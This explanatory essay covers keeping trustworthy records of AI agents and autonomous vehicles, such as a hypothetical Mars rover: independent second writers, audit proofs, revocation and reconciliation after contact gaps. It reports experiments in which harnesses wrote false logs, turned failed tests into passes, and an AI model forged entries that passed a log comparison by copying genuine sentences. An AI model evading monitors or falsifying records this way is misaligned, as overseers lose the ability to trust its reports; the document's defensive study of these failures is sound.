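An AI agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

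The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

Logs can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent refuses them and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. It refused replies, for this reason or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The remaining entries were true and in order, so a reader could not tell from them that anything was missing. A rover's log could similarly show one sensible drive proposal and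 omit the three that the software had rejected just before it.

### What a careful reader can find

Dai and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice that something was wrong with a record. They copied 115 records and changed each copy in one place, by removing an item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They used the changes only after a strong AI model, comparing the two versions side by side, could not pick out the altered copies more often than chance. Three other models and a human panel then judged the records one at a time.

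| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of altered records but also flagged two in five clean ones. Even Claude's 5% false-alarm rate would cause trouble in routine use. If 100 records in 10,000 were altered, Claude would flag 49 of them along with 495 clean ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct.

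The models were much better at identifying the fault that the agent was working on, and did so in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words.

Adding more readers helps only if they make different mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics, in which n reviewers whose misses have correlation ρ are worth

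n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two. A ground team that has ten copies of one model read the rover's log may therefore gain very little.

### A second writer

A second writer is a component outside the AI system's control that keeps its own record of the system's actions. Dai and colleagues put one at the two places a harness can't avoid, where it logged every message between the harness and the model, and every process the harness started or file it changed. A short program then compared this record with the harness's own. An item that appeared only in the outside record had been omitted by the harness, and one that appeared only in the harness's record had been fabricated or rewritten.

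In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of these, but correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. With 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%.

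In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records, using the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Most were flagged for a harmless reason, because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, the comparison flagged one record. A rover team would need to find its own harmless mismatches before launch, using the rover's twin on Earth.

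The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and the outside record, and asked it to insert false items that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the outside record contained that sentence. Letting each outside item match only one item in the harness's record fixed this, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. On a rover, numbering each drive would similarly prevent one real drive from supporting two log entries.

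In the hardest case, the harness changed failed software tests into passes before the results reached either the model or the record, so the outside copy of the messages between harness and model contained the false results too. The second writer had also recorded each test's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The codes revealed the changes in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. A second record is therefore most useful when it comes from as close as possible to the physical effect. If a faulty driving program wrongly reports to both the planner and the log that the wheels turned, a copy of its message won't reveal the error, but the current in the wheel motors can.

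These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes. Text can be matched exactly, but a rover's wheel count agrees only approximately with the distance it covers on the ground, so comparing the two will probably miss more and raise more false alarms.

### The limits of a self-written log

Better logging software can't guarantee that a log is complete and true. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that every action complied with a policy.

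Zhao requires four things to be fixed before anyone checks such a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. There are three possible verdicts:

- Supported: the evidence rules out missing actions, and every action complied.
- Contradicted: the records establish at least one violation.
- Undecidable: the records don't settle the matter, and the auditor names what is missing.

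The proof assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter those records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

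Suppose the policy requires a grant for every hole the rover drills. In one possible history of March, the rover drills holes a and b, both with valid grants. In another, it also drills hole c without a grant, and the planner leaves c out of the log. The log L is identical in the two histories, so any verdict V based only on the log must be identical too:

L(history 1) = L(history 2), so V(L(history 1)) = V(L(history 2))

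A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". The argument about revocation during a contact gap works the same way. Signatures and anchors don't help, because the rover signs and anchors the same two entries in both histories.

It is generous to assume that the audited party never invents actions, since harnesses can be made to invent them. The proof still works without this assumption because both histories remain possible, but an entry in the planner's own log would no longer be enough to prove a violation.

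The operators could avoid the conclusion by showing that unrecorded drilling was impossible, for example because the drill had no power all month. That evidence would also have to come from a source the planner doesn't control.

Contradicting the claim is much easier. One hole without a grant is enough, provided that the record of grants is complete.

### A month of drilling

Zhao applies the method to a fictional company whose agent e-mails documents to outsiders. The same reasoning applies to a rover that drills several rocks in March, each under its own mandate. Its operators say, "both teams approve every hole". A checkable version of this claim is that every hole drilled in March was in a rock named in a grant that both teams had signed before drilling began.

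The planner writes its own log, a server on Earth records the grants, and the drill's motor controller records each time the drill runs. The controller's record doesn't show which rock the drill entered, so a camera that the planner doesn't control photographs every hole.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the configuration, which lets the planner request drilling and requires both signatures | Undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the rover drilled |
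| Hole 1: the log names a grant, the server shows both signatures beforehand, and the drill record and photograph match | This hole complied, but the claim also covers the others |
| Hole 2: the log says "target confirmed" and names no grant; the drill ran, and the server's complete record has no matching grant | The claim is contradicted |
| Hole 3: the log names no grant, and a storage fault erased the server's records for that period | Undecidable for this hole |
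| The log has valid signatures and lists three holes, but the drill ran four times | Undecidable for the fourth run |

For hole 2, the words "target confirmed" show only that the planner's software wrote them. The policy requires a grant on the server, and there isn't one. For hole 3, a grant may have existed, so it would be wrong to report a violation, but the lost records are a separate fault.

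The planner might have drilled a hole on the fourth run without logging it, the logger might have dropped an entry, or engineers might have tested the drill with a direct command. The operators can settle such cases in future by having the motor controller record which program sent each command. Zhao constructed the e-mail case for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real audits.

### Second writers on a remote machine

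A rover can't send all its actions through a server that another department runs, but its hardware offers several partial substitutes. The bus in the table is the internal network that connects a vehicle's computers, motors and instruments.

| Second record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bus recorder | Commands and replies that the log omits or changes | Whether a motor obeyed; anything that stays inside one computer |
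| Actuator counters | Wheel turns, drill runs, valve openings | Where and why the action took place |
| Power telemetry | Energy that no logged action explains | Small actions, such as deleting a file |
| Fuel telemetry | Unlogged use of thrusters or engines | Amounts smaller than the gauge's error |
| Relay's record | Which messages passed through, and when | Everything the rover did without sending a message |

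The team can check the rover's log against its power readings. Suppose the logged actions should have used 780 watt-hours, give or take 50, but the battery supplied 880. A 150-watt drill would use the extra 100 watt-hours in 40 minutes. This doesn't prove that the rover drilled, since a stuck heater could use as much, but it gives the team a discrepancy to investigate. A photograph that takes 5 watts for 10 seconds wouldn't show up, because it uses only about 0.014 watt-hours.

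Fuel use can also be ambiguous evidence. Thummala and colleagues note that a small unauthorized thruster firing can shift a satellite by kilometres over weeks and still look like ordinary drag. An onboard valve counter would distinguish a firing from drag.

Totals can also match by accident, for example if the log is missing one hole and lists another that was never drilled. The team therefore has to match each run by time and duration.

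Another organization may run a relay orbiter, which makes the orbiter's records useful as an outside check. Dai and colleagues used a similar check on their own second writer, whose record the operator could have rewritten. The model's provider had stored all 708 calls from the strictest test, and every copy matched the second writer's record byte for byte. Ports and other vessels keep outside records of ships by tracking their positions. An undersea vehicle usually has no outside record, so its onboard counters are more important.

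### When two recorders are not independent

Two records on one vehicle can come from different programs and still fail together if the programs share a computer, power converter, clock or sensor. If one engineer can update both recorders, anyone who steals that engineer's password can falsify both records.

Sharing is hard to avoid on a spacecraft. Thummala and colleagues describe a circular dependency in which the computer needs power, the power system needs its solar panels to face the Sun, and the system that turns the spacecraft needs the computer. An intruder who controls any one of them can disrupt the others, including any recorders that run on them.

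Ghanem and Al-Bander take a model of shared failure from reliability engineering and apply it to AI auditors, but it fits recorders equally well. If a shared cause makes both recorders miss an action with probability γ, and each otherwise misses it separately with probability q, then

probability that both miss it = γ + (1 − γ)q²

With γ and q both at 0.5%, each recorder misses about 1% of actions. If the misses were independent, only 0.01% of actions would escape both recorders, but the shared cause raises this to about 0.5%, fifty times as much. A third recorder with the same weakness can't bring it below γ.

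Recorders can fail together even if they run different code. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote 27 programs to one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two rover recorders written to the same specification could both miss commands that arrive during a restart.

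The rover's team can check whether a single fault, or someone with a single password, could corrupt both records. If so, the two recorders protect against that threat no better than one would. The drill counter, for example, should have its own memory and measure the motor's rotation itself instead of copying the number from the driving computer.

### What to record when space is short

A full second copy is large. In tests with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues needed an outside record 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, or 2.78 times as stored. Counter readings take up much less space. At 16 bytes for each reading and its time, readings for the rover's 240 actions would take less than 4 kilobytes.

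The Aerospace Corporation considers it desirable but probably impractical for a spacecraft to log everything. Its SPARTA guidance recommends that designers decide early which data they need to explain events on board, and give special attention to commands with serious consequences, such as changing keys, reconfiguring software or firing thrusters. For each of these commands, the log should show which person or process issued it, when, and whether authentication succeeded. The log should also record failed attempts, because repeated failures outside planned contact windows may reveal an intruder. The spacecraft can store the entries and send them at the next scheduled contact.

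For the rover, the priorities might be:

| Priority | Entries | If space runs out |
|---|---|---|
| First | Changes to limits, keys, software and log settings; overrides; drilling and sealing | Keep in two separate memories and send first |
| Second | Other gate decisions, including refusals; drives; motor counters | Keep the counters and combine repeated entries |
| Third | Routine temperatures, extra images, the planner's written reasoning | Keep a sample |

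Fifty 512-byte first-priority entries take about 21 seconds to send at 9.6 kilobits per second. The satellite with ten minutes of contact a day could send them every day and still have most of the window for other data. Each priority level needs its own reserved space, because otherwise a planner that wrote thousands of harmless entries could push out the important ones.

The log also has to show what the recorder left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a short statement of scope for each important record, covering whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what was excluded and why. On the rover, it might read "wheel temperatures from 02:00 to 05:00, one reading in ten kept, battery low". Without such a statement, people on Earth can't tell whether nothing happened that night or the rover didn't record it.

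Designers may undervalue data that helps only after a failure. NASA's Mars Polar Lander sent no telemetry during its descent because its team had decided not to spend resources on anything that didn't directly help it land safely. The lander disappeared on 3 December 1999. According to JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the review board found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down too early, but it had no flight data to confirm this and couldn't rule out six other plausible causes. The board judged the decision defensible for that one project but not for the Mars program, because later landers might have had the same fault.

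### Why logging stops when it is most needed

A spacecraft can stop logging when power is low, and safe mode reduces the evidence further. Thummala and colleagues write that safe mode favours survival over detailed observation, and that recovery often means resets and power cycling. The spacecraft may then work again even though nobody can establish whether it is back in a trustworthy state.

Ships have the same problem. The container ship Dali lost electrical power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed. *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, states that the voyage data recorder had a battery for the microphones on the ship's bridge, as international rules required, but none for the unit that stored instrument readings. The satellite positioning system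 and gyrocompass had backup power and still produced data during the blackouts, but the recorder stored none of it.

The recorder also captured only the bridge's side of telephone calls, so investigators couldn't hear the engine room's answers. The NTSB recommended that recorders store data from every required system that still has power in a blackout, and that they record the engine room's side of these calls.

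Aircraft recorders can also fail at the same moment, so having two does not guarantee a complete record. TRT World's *South Korean crashed jet's black boxes stop recording before impact* reports that the flight data and voice recorders on a Jeju Air jet both stopped about four minutes before it crashed at Muan airport, killing 179 people. The pilots declared an emergency at about the time the recorders stopped.

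A recorder that uses half a watt needs only a one-watt-hour backup battery to run for two hours, which is how long the Dali's microphones had to keep working without ship's power. The rover's recorder could stop recording images and save only commands, motor counters and battery readings. Engineers should test it by cutting the main power during a simulated fault, because a test with full power wouldn't reveal a missing backup battery.

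### Keeping the planner away from the recorder

If the planner can alter the second writer's record, the two accounts are no longer independent. Even a planner that isn't hostile might delete old log files because they are large and it needs space for a new map, just as it would delete old images.

The planner should therefore be unable to edit, delete or pause the recorder's entries, change its settings or clock, cut its power or install its software. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues enforced a similar separation by giving the two writers separate database accounts and forcing all outgoing network traffic through the logging program. A rover's recorder could monitor the bus through a receive-only connection. The planner could still submit notes, as long as the recorder labels them as the planner's.

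Read access is also a risk. The AI model that defeated the first version of the comparison had been given the comparison's rules and the outside record, and it found the one kind of false entry they allowed. A planner that can read the recorder could similarly learn which actions are not recorded.

The team also has to decide what the rover may do if the recorder breaks. The gate could block drilling and other irreversible actions until the rover regains contact with Earth, while still allowing heaters, communication and photographs. That is reasonable for a day or two, but if the damage is permanent, keeping the block would end the rover's sampling. People on Earth would have to decide whether the remaining records are good enough to let it drill again.

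### Written reasoning as evidence

None of these recorders shows why the planner chose an action. Many language models write out reasoning before they act, so the log might contain the sentence "I took the northern route because the southern slope is steeper". That explanation can help an investigator, but it comes from the same model that made the decision. Dai and colleagues classify an agent's own words as narration and don't count them as support for what it did. A second writer's copy proves that the model produced the sentence, but the sentence may still be false.

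A log may also lack the model's reasoning. In the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent only tool calls, with no accompanying text. Researchers found in 2026 that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. A log with no suspicious text is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

The team can check part of the explanation against the map that the planner used. If the northern slope was the steeper one, the stated reason is false. To find out whether the slopes affected the choice, engineers can run the same planner on the rover's twin, first with the original map and then with the two slopes swapped. Such models can answer differently each time, so each map needs many runs. If the twin goes north in 90 of 100 runs with the original map and 88 of 100 with the swapped one, the slopes probably weren't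 the reason.

Engineers can test a logged decision by repeating it, but only if the log identifies the planner's exact version, its instructions, the map and the sensor data it received. The log can record digests in place of files that Earth already has, so the entry can be short. These details are often more useful than a long written explanation.

Written reasoning deserves more weight when it reveals a problem than when it is reassuring. If the planner writes that the gate checks the rover's tilt only at the start of a drive, the team should test the gate before the next drive, regardless of what the planner did next.

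## Restoring contact: reconciling actions, permissions and queued commands

When contact resumes, the rover's log reaches Earth and the queued commands reach the rover. The commands are the more urgent problem because operators wrote them for the rover's earlier location and number of working wheels, both of which may have changed. Eurasia Review calls reconnection "a separate safety event" because the first command in the queue, though right when operators sent it, may be wrong by the time the spacecraft receives it.

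Suppose a fault in the relay orbiter cuts off contact with the hypothetical rover from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday. The rover continues to operate under its mandate and heads for an outcrop 40 metres to the east. It keeps a configuration number, which it increases whenever its software, limits or working equipment changes.

| Day | On Mars | On Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Six wheels work; the configuration number is 41 | Teams receive the rover's last report at noon |
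| Tuesday | The rover drives 30 metres east; a wheel then fails, the gate cuts the daily driving limit from 150 metres to 20, and the configuration number rises to 42 | The driving team sends command 119, "drive 40 metres east" |
| Wednesday | The computer restarts during a 15-metre drive; the planner later schedules drilling for 14:00 on Thursday | The science team decides to save the tube for a better rock and sends command 120, which revokes the sampling grant |
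| Thursday | The orbiter delivers both commands at noon | Teams wait for the rover's report |

Command 119 is genuine, and the rover has never executed it. But the rover has already driven 39 of the 40 metres by itself, so executing the command now would take it 39 metres past the outcrop. The gate would block the drive because a wheel has failed, but it might have allowed the drive if all six wheels worked.

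### What a message's lifetime guarantees

*RFC 9171*, the Internet standard for the current version of the Bundle Protocol, gives every stored message a lifetime. The sender states how long after its creation the message will remain useful, and a relay must delete the message once it is older than that.

Command 119 is still valid on Thursday if the driving team gave it a lifetime of five days, but with a lifetime of one day, the orbiter would have deleted it on Wednesday. Short lifetimes are a simple protection for drive commands, but the team has to choose them in advance, and this wheel failed within hours. A revocation, by contrast, should last at least as long as the grant it withdraws, because otherwise a relay could delete the revocation while the permission was still valid.

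A lifetime doesn't guarantee that the message will arrive, and a relay may delete it early if storage runs short. The lifetime also stops applying once the protocol delivers the message to the rover's software. A drive command that arrives one minute before it expires could wait in the rover's queue for days unless that software checks the command's age.

Relays need a reliable clock to work out a message's age. If the orbiter's clock is two days slow, the orbiter will keep a message for seven days when it should expire after five. The standard lets relays without an accurate clock add up the time a message has spent in storage and in flight, but that doesn't help if nobody knows the clock is wrong.

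Operators can ask for a delivery report, but the report shows only that the message reached the receiving software, not that the software acted on it. Such reports are off by default because they can flood the network. One message that passes through N nodes can generate

1 + 2(N − 1)

reports, or seven for a path from the control centre through a ground station and an orbiter to the rover. Operators can also cancel a transmission, which deletes the sender's copy if it still has one. This doesn't recall the copy that is already on the orbiter.

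### Commands that depend on the expected state

The driving team can protect itself better by writing its assumptions into the command:

execute 119 only if configuration = 41 and distance from Monday's position ≤ 2 metres

Both conditions fail on Thursday, so the rover rejects the command and reports why. The team only had to state what it believed about the rover when it planned the drive, not foresee a broken wheel.

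Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, applies this idea to AI agents in companies. An agent may work for hours from a copy of the rules and facts while the originals change. Salas therefore treats the agent's result as a proposal. Just before the action takes effect, a central service compares everything the proposal relied on with the current versions. If something relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent redoes the work.

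In this design, an agent that can't reach the service has to pause, which would leave the rover idle for three days. But the same check works with the roles reversed, since after a contact gap the rover's gate has the current state and the people on Earth have the outdated copy.

The check should cover only what a command depends on. A failed wheel doesn't affect a photograph, but if the failure changes the configuration number, a photograph command that requires configuration 41 will be rejected. Separate version numbers for the wheels, arm and map avoid this. In one of Salas's tests, the service withdrew a component that eight of 16 tasks depended on. It completed those eight with a replacement and let the others keep the original. The method can't catch an unlisted dependency, so a stale driving command may still pass if the driving team forgets to list the wheels.

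*RFC 9675*, which describes how to manage devices over disrupted networks, recommends that a device check all preconditions before it changes anything, and that it mark whether each value is "fresh". A condition such as "tilt below 10 degrees" should fail if a rover last measured its tilt before its latest drive. The document also advises against identifiers whose meaning depends on the current configuration, because both sides would have to resynchronize them after a gap. Similarly, the destination of a command to drive "forty metres east" depends on where the rover starts, while a map coordinate is fixed.

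Conditions also prevent one team's change from silently overwriting another's. If two teams send changes that both require configuration 42, the first change raises the number to 43 and the rover rejects the second. However, one rejection can block every later command that relied on the rejected one, and with one contact a day, the team may lose a day's work.

### Reconciliation in seven steps

Reconciliation means comparing state, authority and records on both sides before new consequential commands take effect. For the rover, it could go like this:

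1. **Authenticate both sides.** The rover checks commands 119 and 120, and Earth checks the rover's report. Each message carries its own proof, so neither side has to wait for a login.
2. **Exchange log digests.** The rover proves that its log extends the version Earth held on Monday. It then sends only the new entries. If there are 430 of them at 512 bytes each, this takes about three minutes at 9.6 kilobits per second. If the digests conflict, the teams investigate before they go on.
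3. **List the actions done, refused and pending.** Wednesday's interrupted drive doesn't fit any of these groups, because the log shows its start but no result. *Matoi* (2026), a design for authorizing AI agents, classifies such a step as "unknown", since it may have taken effect before the crash. The wheel counters show nine metres, so the team doesn't assume 15 metres or repeat the drive.
4. **Settle the grants.** A separate lease for laser measurements expired on Wednesday evening, and the log shows no later shots. The driving grant is still valid, with the lower limit. The sampling grant ends because command 120 revokes it.
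5. **Compare configurations.** Earth's files show 41 and the rover's show 42. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires a system that has restarted to look up the real state again and compare it with any old permit before using that permit. The rover therefore finds its position from new images and tests its wheels.
6. **Resolve conflicts.** The teams withdraw command 119 and plan a 15-metre drive towards the better rock, starting from the measured position.
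7. **Accept consequential commands.** Earth signs a statement of the agreed log position and configuration number, and the new drive command requires both.

Step 6 needs a rule for resolving disagreements between Earth and the rover. It makes sense to let Earth decide what the rover may do, but to rely on measurements to establish what has happened. Updating a file can't fix a broken wheel, and a revoked grant remains revoked even if the planner has already scheduled the drilling.

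In step 4, the teams have to compare the records of who granted what as well as the current permissions, because Choi and colleagues showed that identical permissions can require different decisions after a revocation. Choi and colleagues also distinguish between keeping a permission that has lost its source on file as inactive and deleting it. Suppose the sampling program's permission came only from the planner's grant. If the gate keeps that permission on file, it can become active again when Earth gives the planner a new grant next month, so deleting it is safer for drilling.

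A log can be consistent but incomplete. Salas let agents perform eight actions with their own passwords, bypassing the central service. The service's records remained internally consistent but included none of these actions. Comparing them with a separate journal kept by the receiving system revealed all eight. In step 3, the rover's motor counters and other separate records serve the same purpose.

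### What happens while Earth is checking

When Mars is at its farthest, the rover's report takes 3 minutes to send and 22 to travel. If the teams then meet for an hour, their answer reaches the rover at 13:47, 13 minutes before it is due to drill. If the meeting runs over by more than 13 minutes, the answer will arrive too late.

The revocation should therefore take effect as soon as the rover has authenticated it, without waiting for the other steps. It names one grant and only removes authority, so it does little harm even if it is out of date. Some other commands that sound cautious still have to wait with the rest, because they could do harm if they are out of date. An old command to switch off a heater could damage the rover, and an old "stop" could leave it on a slope.

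The link may also fail again before reconciliation finishes. The rover should then keep the revocation and resume acting under the authority it still has from the mandate. If it stayed on hold instead, an attacker could keep it idle by interrupting each attempt.

Acknowledgements can get lost too. Suppose the rover takes a photograph but its confirmation never reaches Earth, so the team sends the same command again. The rover should recognise the command's number and return the recorded result without taking another photograph. Salas tested this with one lost acknowledgement in each of three runs, and no action happened twice.

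Eurasia Review recommends testing such situations before launch, with an outdated command, sensors that have only partly recovered and an observation opportunity that expires while contact is lost. Engineers can run all three tests on the rover's twin.

### Why "cancelled" doesn't prove that a task has stopped

Suppose Earth had cancelled the planner's sampling task instead of revoking the grant, and the planner had replied "cancelled". The drilling job would still be in the sampling program's timetable, and the drill could start at 14:00. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found this kind of failure in all six agent frameworks tested, with actions able to take effect after the framework had reported the task cancelled.

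*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* sets out a protocol for showing that a revoked grant can't cause any further actions. It calls this condition root-scoped quiescence, where the root is the original grant. Other work may continue under other grants. The protocol has three main parts:

- **A cut:** the issuer permanently retires the current version of the grant, so nobody can extend it or pass it on.
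- **Fences:** every component that can carry out an action installs a barrier against the old version. On the rover, the drill's controller would refuse any request that arrived under it afterwards. Actions that the controller had already accepted get a receipt.
- **Accounting for messages in transit:** every message sent under the old grant has its own number and needs exactly one recorded end. Either a known component accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired under an enforced deadline.

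The accounting is necessary because the planner's outbox and the sampling program's inbox can both be empty while a drilling request is on its way between them. Comparing totals isn't enough either. If the planner sent messages 7 and 8, and the records show an end for messages 8 and 9, both totals are two but message 7 is still missing. The protocol therefore compares the messages themselves:

messages sent before the cut = messages with a recorded end

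There are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example on the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | All fences are in place, and the records account for every action and message | The drill's controller has its fence, and the 14:00 job has ended |
| Not quiescent | Evidence shows that the old grant may still have an effect | The 14:00 job is still waiting and nothing blocks it |
| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The arm's controller hasn't answered since the restart |

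A component's silence, however long, is not grounds for changing a result from "indeterminate" to "quiescent". If the component offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check its work, operators would see the same thing whether or not it still had a job waiting. A component that never answers can therefore prevent a "quiescent" result indefinitely. The team can still use the rover, but its plans shouldn't depend on the drill staying still.

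The protocol's designers ran 17 prepared cases, and all ended as expected. The most informative cases tested an action that a program had already scheduled. The action still went through in both cases with only a cancellation and in the one case with a cut but no fence. In both cases with a cut and a fence, the receiving component refused it. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had started before the cut and was using old information. A separate checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the designers had deliberately falsified.

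These tests ran on a local computer, with harmless records in place of real actions. They are good evidence that the fence caused the difference in results and that the software follows its rules. They did not cover a remote service, a long delay or a drill. A real controller would also have to enforce the fence on every path to the motor.

The protocol's main limit is that it can't undo anything physical. If the rover had drilled on Wednesday, the hole would remain and the tube would be used, even if the records fully accounted for the drilling and the grant was quiescent. Drilling that began a minute before the fence may also continue to the end. Stopping it takes a separate command, which could jam the drill in the rock. Salas similarly treats compensating for an earlier action as a new action that needs its own permission.

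### Machines that return with conflicting records

Reconciliation is harder when several machines regain contact together, because their records may conflict. Suppose two underwater vehicles work on the same pipeline. One closes a valve at 10:00 and the other opens it at 10:10, but the second vehicle's clock is 20 minutes slow, so it records the opening at 09:50. Sorted by recorded time, the records show a closed valve when it is actually open.

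Computers can agree on one version of events without finding out whether it is true. In *Cassandra* (2026), a method for keeping shared records, groups that lose contact continue with provisional entries. When the link returns, a fixed rule leads every correctly working computer to the same version of the record. This suits records that the computers can still change, but their choice doesn't affect whether a valve is open or closed, so the crew has to check it.

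Under another rule in *Matoi*, the system marks a conflict if an unfinished step matches two different records in one reconciliation. The step then stays "unknown", even if a later check finds only one match. For example, the mark would remain if a vehicle should have filled one sample bottle but had two different records of doing so. Someone could still count the bottles, but the software couldn't resolve the conflict by repeating the check until it found only one match.

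Two machines may also both act as if they are in charge. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) gives each period of control a generation number, which rises when control passes from one vehicle to the other, for example from 3 to 4. Once the valve's controller has received proof of generation 4, it rejects new commands from generation 3. The controller has to make this check itself because it is the last trusted component before the action. The method fails if both vehicles can declare themselves generation 4, so their owners have to prevent that beforehand, for example by requiring a majority vote or naming one owner.

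### Different versions of the rules

A vehicle may also return with version 7 of a policy after the ship has adopted version 8. The crew should judge the vehicle's past actions by version 7, but still check whether those actions caused a problem that version 8 was meant to prevent. The log therefore has to show which version the vehicle applied to each decision. Before the vehicle does anything new, it needs version 8, and its queued jobs must be rechecked.

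Running different versions of a rule can cause problems even when each version is reasonable. *RFC 9675* warns that different rules on different devices may produce oscillations. For example, one controller in a mine might have an old rule that starts a pump when the water is above 2 metres, while another has a new rule that stops the same pump when the water is below 3 metres. At 2.5 metres, the controllers would keep switching the pump on and off.

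Salas ran three local gates on one computer and measured how long they applied different versions of a rule after it changed. The mismatch lasted 174 milliseconds in a normal run and 341 milliseconds when the last gate received the change late. Across a contact gap, it could last for days.

Operators can shorten it by sending the new rules early with a fixed starting time, but this depends on accurate clocks. In another of Salas's tests, a gate that relied only on its faulty clock let an action through 26 milliseconds before the changeover. A longer pause around the changeover reduces this risk. For example, a vehicle whose clock could be off by 31 seconds could suspend the affected actions from one minute before the changeover until one minute after. A vehicle that never received the new rules won't pause, so other machines shouldn't rely on it to follow the new rules until it reports the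 new version.

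## Human oversight when nobody can intervene in time

When the driving team reads on Thursday about a drive that the rover made on Tuesday, it is too late to stop it. A sceptic could say that nobody oversaw that drive at all:

1. People oversee an action meaningfully only if they can change its outcome.
2. During a contact gap, nobody can change the outcome of what the system does.
3. Therefore, nobody meaningfully oversees the system during a contact gap.

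A contact gap rules out human oversight only if people must be able to change the outcome while the action is under way, and that requirement is too strict. An engineer who installs automatic brakes on a railway controls what happens when a driver misses a red signal, even if the engineer is asleep at the time. If control beforehand also counts, oversight is still possible, because the driving team could have narrowed the rover's corridor on Monday morning while the link still worked.

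Controls set beforehand cover only what people thought of, and a review afterwards affects only later actions. If the rover does something permitted that causes harm nobody expected and nobody can undo, then nobody could have prevented it. People can make such actions rarer by deciding carefully what to permit.

Even a working link doesn't guarantee oversight. An instructor with a good radio and a clear view called three times to an unconscious F-16 pilot, but an automatic system saved the aircraft.

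### Control before the gap, at contact and afterwards

| When | What people can do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gap | Set limits, test the system, refuse to authorize it | Situations that the limits and tests didn't cover |
| At contact | Renew, narrow or refuse authority; send repairs | Whatever happens before the next contact |
| Afterwards | Review the actions and change later authority | Harm already done; errors that left no trace in the records |

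Tests give people a reason to grant authority, but a clean result proves less than it seems to. If the rover's twin on Earth completes n independent drives without a serious error, the true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / n

If the planner completes 300 test drives without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. That bound holds only if the test drives resemble the real ones. For example, tests on a course without soft sand provide no evidence of how the planner handles it.

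During contact, people control the system by deciding whether it keeps its authority. This works only if the authority expires when nobody decides. If a script on Earth renews the rover's lease every morning, the rover in effect has permanent permission. People also need time to decide. With 430 new log entries to read in a ten-minute pass, an operator has about 1.4 seconds for each, so operators need either a short list of the important entries or a lease that lasts until they have finished reading the log.

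A review afterwards is oversight only if it can change something, such as the rover's next mandate. It works well against errors that recur. Suppose the planner drives too close to sand once in every contact gap, and reviewers notice with probability d each time. On average, the error happens 1/d times before they stop it, which is twice if d is 50% and ten times if d is 10%. But review can't prevent the first occurrence, so it can't stop the rover from making an irreversible mistake such as sealing its last sample tube with the wrong rock inside.

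People should therefore decide on irreversible actions before the communications gap, and can leave more of the reversible ones to later review.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that machines should be under such control but not on what it was. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

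The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and with the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that people be able to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

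Neither condition requires anybody to be watching, so a rover can meet both while out of contact. A weapon may fail both even if its operator presses "approve" every few seconds. These conditions answer the sceptic's general argument, but they are harder to test than whether somebody could have stopped the system.

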